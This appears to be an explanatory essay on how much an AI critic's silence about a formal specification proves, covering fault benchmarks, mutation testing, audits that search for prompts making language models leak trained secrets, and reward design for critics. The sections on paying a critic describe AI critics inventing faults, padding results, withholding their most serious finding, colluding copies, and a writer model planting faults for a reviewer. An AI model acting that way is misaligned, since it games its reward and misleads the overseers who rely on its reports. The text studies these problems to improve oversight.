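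The way researchers produce the faults also affects what they measure. When they insert a fault deliberately, they know where it is. But a program that changes "0001" to "001" doesn't make the same mistakes as someone who misunderstands a requirement. SpecGuard's benchmark also contains only contradictions, so it excludes omissions, such as tests that ignore half of the task description. Omission was by far the most common fault in the SWE-Proof experiment.

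Some of the labels are questionable too. In 51 of SpecGuard's 349 tasks, the corrupted test concerns something the task description never mentions. For example, one description is about joining matrices, but the alteration changed an expected entry in a matrix product from 6 to 8. The test is wrong, but it doesn't contradict the description. A judge could reasonably answer "no conflict", and the benchmark would still count this as a miss.

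This could explain some of the judge's poor result, but probably not all of it. Even if the judge cleared all 51 of these tasks, it would still have wrongly cleared about 88 of the remaining 298, or 30%. SpecGuard wrongly cleared about 9% of the same 298 tasks.

Test suites have the opposite weakness, since they count a faulty specification as correct if it passes. If 7% to 10% of the 336 contest specifications that passed were faulty, as in AUXSPEC, there would be 24 to 34 faulty ones. The judge rejected 26 of the 336. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct rejections, although the hacks probably make the contest tests harder to pass than AUXSPEC's. Someone would have to read the 26 specifications to find out.

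Faults that developers ran into in practice are harder to collect. Biyani and Dvijotham searched GitHub for phrases such as "wrong assertion" and confirmed by hand 22 recent cases where a test conflicted with what the developers intended. The collection therefore contains only conflicts that somebody had already noticed. SpecGuard reported a conflict in nine cases, found none in one and was inconclusive on twelve. It detected 41% of these conflicts, compared with 57% on the corrupted tasks, but 22 cases are too few to tell whether real conflicts are harder to detect.

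All of these studies needed an answer key, such as the Codeforces checker, an original test or a reference specification, and specifications of AI behavior have none. The results still give a reason to distrust a judge's approval of a behavior specification, and to expect translation errors if someone writes one formally. But they don't provide an error rate for such a review, because measuring one would require people to agree on a set of cases and the right answer to each.

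## What an AI critic's silence shows, and how rewards shape its reports

Suppose a critic spends a night on the repaired pump formula, *G(alarm → (stopped W ack))*, and reports nothing. Its silence doesn't prove that the formula permits no bad behavior. That claim covers infinitely many permitted traces, while a single bad one would refute it. A machine can't test the claim until someone defines "bad" in a formal language.

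If "bad" is defined, a solver can sometimes settle whether the formula permits a bad trace. Suppose "bad" means that the pump runs at a step where an alarm sounds and nobody acknowledges it, which is *F(alarm ∧ ¬ack ∧ ¬stopped)* in LTL. A solver will find no trace that satisfies both this formula and *W*, because *W* requires the pump to be stopped whenever an alarm sounds and nobody acknowledges it. This proves that every trace *W* permits is free of this behavior. But *W* still permits trace A, in which the pump never runs, and this definition of "bad" doesn't cover that case.

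### Clean searches for leaked secrets

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study the same asymmetry in language models that might reveal a secret. A prompt that makes the model print the secret proves that it leaks, and anyone can check this by running the prompt. For models in general, with a limit on prompt length, they prove that deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete and that certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete. A safe model may therefore have no short proof of its safety that a program could check quickly, unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers believe is false.

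Some systems are easier to certify because of how they are built. For example, a trusted filter that replaces every output it recognizes as a leak with a fixed safe reply guarantees, without any search, that no leak it recognizes gets through. But if the model disguises the secret in a way the filter's program can't decode, the filter lets it through.

Feng and Stiller also measured how often a limited search misses a leak. They trained models on invented 16-character secrets, then trained the models to refuse requests for them. For each secret, they built 4,096 prompts by combining eight choices for each of four features, such as the role the user claims to have. They ran all the prompts on 48 secret-model pairs, and 30 pairs leaked on at least one prompt.

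An auditor who picked 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would miss every leak in 41% of those 30 pairs, on average. Most of the misses come from 13 pairs that leaked on seven prompts or fewer. If a pair leaks on only one prompt, the auditor has to try 3,892 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding the leak.

A more sophisticated search can also miss real problems. Feng and Stiller ran an automated search that rewrote its own prompts and got credit for outputs that matched part of a secret. They could compare it with the complete check for 30 pairs. After 256 queries, the search had found nothing for 15 of them, but the complete check showed that ten of those 15 leaked. The two methods used different families of prompts, so this doesn't cleanly measure the search's error rate, but it is still a poor record for an audit that had a program to recognize every success.

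### What 3,000 clean trials are worth

Random sampling has the advantage that it comes with a number. If each independent trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*

For 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. The same reasoning applies to the leaks, with a small correction because the list of prompts is finite. Feng and Stiller calculate that if 256 of the 4,096 prompts are checked and none leaks, the bound still allows for 46 leaking prompts among the rest.

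The bound holds only for the distribution that the trials came from. Suppose a program generates 20-step pump traces by flipping a coin for each variable at each step. The pump never runs in about one trace per million, so 3,000 traces have only a 0.3% chance of including such a trace. The engineers could truthfully report a failure rate below 0.1% without ever seeing the trace that exposes the formula's most obvious fault.

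Random tests can still expose weak specifications when the faults are common enough. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a blog post announcement copied by sanjarcode, reports that such tests flagged around 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak.

A critic's search doesn't have a bound of this kind, because the critic chooses each attempt based on the previous ones. Its 3,000 attempts might all be variations on a jammed button, or they might be far better than random ones, since a critic that understands pumps would probably think of trace A immediately. The engineers can't tell which from the number of attempts.

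### Searching everything up to a bound

Another option is to check every trace up to a fixed size. The three pump variables have eight possible combinations at each position of a lasso, and the loop can return to any position, so there are 8³ × 3 = 1,536 lassos with three positions and about 10.7 billion with ten. A checker could go through the 1,536 almost instantly. For longer lassos, engineers use a solver that rules out many at a time.

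If this search finds nothing, it proves that no trace within the bound contains a fault, but a fault may need a longer trace. Suppose the engineers add a clause that lets the pump restart after it has waited 20 steps for a nurse. No lasso with ten positions can show this restart, because a pump that stays stopped for 20 steps has gone all the way round the loop and so stays stopped forever. For LTL there is always a length beyond which searching longer lassos finds no new faults, but that length can be far too large to search in practice.

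Exhaustive results can also depend on how the tests were run, if the object under test is a real system. Feng and Stiller ran their 4,096 prompts both in groups of eight and one at a time. For one pairing of model and secret, the model leaked the secret on a single prompt in the grouped run and on none in the one-at-a-time run, so the verdict changed from unsafe to safe. A checker that evaluates a formula on a trace doesn't have this problem.

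### Mutating the specification

If a team already has a program and a proof that it meets the specification, they can use both to look for weaknesses in the specification. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adapts mutation testing for this. The tool makes one small change to the specification, such as replacing ≤ with <, and discards the change if the result is equivalent to the original, weaker than it, or trivially true. Otherwise it runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the changed version "survives", which means the program meets a stricter specification than the one its developers wrote. The developers then look at what the original permits but the changed version forbids, and decide whether they want to allow it.

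The same idea applies to the pump. Suppose the real pump always stops when an alarm sounds, even if a nurse acknowledges the alarm immediately. The pump then also satisfies the stricter formula *G(alarm → (stopped ∧ (stopped W ack)))*. Trace B satisfies only the weaker formula, so comparing the two would lead the engineers to it.

Goldweber and colleagues tested 14 specifications, six of them from real verified systems. They found 61 surviving changes and judged 13 of them false alarms because the weakness was intended. They also found ten faults across the six real systems, but mutation gave the first hint in only two of the systems. They found five of the faults with a much simpler check for inputs or outputs that the postcondition ignores. Two of those five were in an Amazon Web Services encryption library, whose specification was so weak that a function returning a single zero byte for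 every message would have passed.

The remaining three came from tests the researchers wrote by hand for a protocol that lets computers agree on a blockchain. The specification's model of a malicious participant was too restricted in one respect and too free in others. These errors cancelled out, so the overall proof passed.

The specification may still be wrong when no change survives. One of the team's deliberately faulty specifications required a sorting method to return a list in ascending order but not to keep the same elements, so an empty list would satisfy it. With a correct sorting program, the tool tried 50 changes and none survived. Goldweber and colleagues explain that the program's proof failed on the changed versions because it contained extra details. They also warn that if the specification and the program contain the same mistake, the tool may find no difference between them.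 The method has nothing to compare when a fault lies outside the vocabulary, as with the pump's dose rate.

*MutDafny* (2025) describes a tool that plants bugs in the program instead, as FormalBench does. Goldweber and colleagues had decided against this because programs are longer than specifications and many changes to a program are harmless, so a person would have to sort through more false alarms.

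### Can models find a counterexample that exists?

A critic's silence is better evidence if the critic usually finds faults when they are there. Early results were discouraging. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 wrong solutions to programming contest problems. For each one, a model had to write code that printed a valid input on which the solution failed. The team removed cases that random inputs could expose within a minute. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model tested, broke fewer than 9% of the solutions, although its contest rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the problems. Showing it a correct solution raised its success rate only to 9.3%.

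Newer models do much better on other tasks. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, created false statements by removing one condition from each of a set of true theorems in undergraduate mathematics. A program checks whether a proposed counterexample satisfies the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion. Six commercial models from the DeepSeek and Gemini families found a valid counterexample on the first attempt for between 42% and 58% of 201 such statements. The two benchmarks are too different to show how much of the gap comes from better models, but even the best commercial model failed on the first attempt for about four in ten of the false statements.

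In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave models a harder test, with 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried each conjecture first. The 118 it left unresolved went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and then to GPT-6 Astra Pro, and the two later models proposed counterexamples to 21 of them. Another instance of the same model checked the proposals, but no human experts did, so some may be wrong. Still, the example shows how quickly a clean result can go out of date, so if a critic finds nothing in a specification this year, it's worth running a stronger one next year.

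Many of the counterexamples relied on loose wording. One model refuted a conjecture about graphs with a single-vertex graph, which it labelled a "literal counterexample". Jenne and colleagues suspect that the mathematicians never meant to include such cases. These counterexamples are mostly a nuisance in mathematics, but a reviewer of a formal specification often needs to know about them, because the verifier will apply the literal wording to every program.

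### Training a critic to stay silent

Zouak and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to find counterexamples, using only false statements as training examples. They then tested whether it could still recognize true theorems, using the same style of prompt as in training. The table gives results from one training run of each kind.

| Training | Refutes false statements | Recognizes true theorems |
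|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% |
| Imitating counterexamples | 35% | 0% |
| Imitation, then reward with partial credit | 50% | 34% |
| Imitation, then reward only for full success | 50% | 65% |

The model trained only to imitate counterexamples gave one for every theorem. When the researchers asked it directly whether each theorem was true or false, it answered "false" for 70% of the true ones.

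The two reward schemes led to different results because they scored giving up differently. With partial credit, a readable but wrong counterexample scored between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on how many of the conditions it met, while answering "NONE" brought a penalty of 0.20. The model therefore always scored higher by submitting a readable counterexample than by answering "NONE". With the other scheme, both responses scored zero, so a wrong counterexample had no advantage over "NONE". Across four training runs, the two schemes differed by an average of 33 points in recognizing true theorems but were about equally good at refuting false statements.

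These results come from small models and textbook mathematics, but they suggest that anyone training a critic on faulty specifications should also give it specifications they believe are correct and count how often it objects. The critic's success rate on faulty specifications doesn't measure whether it can leave a good one alone. Counting only the faults found would have made the two reward schemes look the same.

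### What a payment per trace buys

Suppose the engineers reward a critic for each trace that the checker confirms. The critic can take trace A, add an acknowledgement at step 5, and submit the result as a new trace. It can then do the same at step 6, and so on indefinitely. The checker will correctly confirm every trace with almost no computation, but the engineers still have to look at them and will learn nothing after the first.

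Feng and Stiller's data show why the number of confirmed examples is a bad measure of a search. They compared random selection of prompts with a rule that favored prompts resembling earlier successes. With 256 prompts per pair, the rule typically found 28% of the leaking prompts, against an expected 6% for random selection. But it found no leaks in about 43% of the leaking pairs, which was no better than random selection. The rule gets no useful feedback until it finds a first leak, and after that it mostly finds similar ones.

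Rewarding the critic for each trace also gives it a reason to ignore the dose rate, since the objection "Nothing limits the dose rate" comes with no trace and earns nothing. More worryingly, the critic may earn more by holding back its most serious finding. If trace A would make the engineers rewrite the formula, and the rewrite would also remove 50 minor faults, the critic earns more by reporting the minor faults first. Engineers who stop reading after ten reports would then never see trace A. None of these experiments measured whether critics withhold findings, so this concern rests only on the incentive.

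Some evidence suggests that people create faults because others are rewarded for finding them. Contestants on Codeforces earn points for successful hacks. While building REFUTE, Sinha and colleagues found that 21 of 345 wrong solutions contained code that someone had deliberately inserted to fail on one unlikely number. They suspect it was bait for contestants seeking those points. A company that rewards one copy of an AI system for reviewing specifications written by another copy should probably consider that the writer might plant faults for the reviewer to find.

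### What a payment for persuasion buys

If a critic were rewarded for objections that convince people, it could be rewarded for an objection about the dose rate. But it would also be rewarded for inventing a fault if the reviewer believed it.

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that criticizes code, and found that it both invented faults and missed real ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes how contractors inserted bugs into code and then rated critiques of it. They judged whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it left out any severe problem, and whether it included invented bugs or trivial complaints. A model can usually score better on the first two with a long critique that covers many points, so rewarding only those two would encourage it to list everything it can think of.

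OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring bugs, partly because CriticGPT made fewer trivial complaints and invented problems less often. OpenAI could also adjust how aggressively the system looked for problems. A more aggressive search missed fewer bugs but invented more. The meaning of a critic's silence therefore depends partly on a setting its developers chose.

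For a later code reviewer, OpenAI favored precision over recall, accepting more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, according to ZenML's summary, *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). Inside the company, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents automated review as a way to check code when AI systems write more of it than people can read. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz gave the share of positive reactions as 80%.

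Both figures measure how people respond to the reviewer's comments, so a bug it doesn't report affects neither. Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game its checks. A developer who sees no comment and merges the code treats the silence as approval, even though OpenAI tuned the reviewer to leave out uncertain findings.

The open-source project curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, shows what can happen when outsiders are paid for finding faults. It used to offer between $500 and $10,000 for a security flaw. In a talk reported by LWN, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that one report in six used to describe a real flaw, but that the rate fell to roughly one in 20 or 30 after people started sending reports written by AI. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl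 will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

The bounty was for real flaws, so an invented one should have earned nothing. People still sent many invented reports, because sending one cost almost nothing and the curl team had to do the checking. Suppose a report costs 10 cents to generate. With a bounty of $500, the sender breaks even if one report in 5,000 is valid. If each takes half an hour to examine, the team spends 2,500 hours to find that one flaw. An automatic checker removes most of this work for traces that the formula forbids, but none of it for permitted traces that turn out to be harmless.

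ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* describes seven unwanted reports that curl received within 16 hours. Some identified real bugs, which took a good while to deal with, but none identified a security vulnerability. A confirmed trace can also waste time if it is correct but irrelevant.

AI is also only part of the explanation. A news report quoted in mjtsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* says Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. The blog's May 2026 update quotes him on Anthropic's offer to give open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation. So curl's maintainers had reason to want AI critics, but not to pay strangers for whatever the critics produced.

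### Measuring and paying a critic

Planted faults are the most direct way to find out what silence is worth. The engineers damage some specifications on purpose, mix them with the others, and count how many of the faults the critic finds. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a formula has a serious fault, and the critic finds 80% of the planted ones and never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

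(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

But if planted faults are easier to find than real ones, and the critic finds only 40% of the real ones, the remaining chance of a fault is about 20%. SWE-Proof's clean final audits can't show how often its auditors detect faults, because its procedure had already revised every specification that an auditor broke.

The planted faults should therefore resemble the ones that people and models make, including omissions, which are very common. The engineers could delete a clause, or delete a variable such as *fast* along with every clause that uses it. A critic that can submit only traces will miss the second kind of omission, and the engineers will then know that its silence isn't evidence that no variable is missing. The critic mustn't have access to the undamaged version, or it could find every planted fault by comparing the two.

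A competing critic makes it riskier to withhold a fault, because the other critic may report it first and take the reward. The overlap between two critics' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both have missed. If one finds ten faults, the other finds eight and four are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. They have found 14 between them, so about six remain. This assumes that the critics find faults independently. Two copies of one model will tend to find and miss the same faults, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. They might also both withhold the same fault. Critics from different developers are a better choice, though they will probably miss some of the same faults too.

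Traces and objections need different rewards because they can go wrong in different ways. For traces, the engineers could give one reward per repair. If a single change to the formula would remove 1,000 of the critic's traces, those traces would count as one finding. A larger reward for serious faults, kept open until the review ends, would reduce the benefit of submitting minor faults first. People would have to judge how serious each fault is, so this reward couldn't be fully automatic.

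For prose objections, the critic could earn one point when people uphold an objection, lose *c* points when they reject it, and score zero for silence. To maximize its expected score, the critic should object whenever it estimates that the chance of being upheld is above *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% when *c* = 1 and 20% when *c* = 0.25. A team reviewing a pump would probably choose a low penalty and accept more false alarms, while curl's maintainers might want a high one.

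The weakness of this scheme is that an objection is upheld if the critic convinces someone, even if the fault is invented. To reduce this problem, the engineers could have a second person investigate a random sample of the upheld objections without seeing the critic's arguments. They could then take back the points for any invented faults. They could also sample the rejected objections, since a reviewer who is tired of reports may dismiss a real fault.

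A critic that finds nothing could still submit a list for the engineers to check, with the formal definitions of "bad" that it gave to the solver, the longest lasso it covered, and the kinds of fault it didn't look for. A program can repeat the solver's searches, so the critic can't earn credit for searches it never ran. If the list doesn't mention a pump that never runs, an engineer can ask about it before anyone treats the silence as approval.
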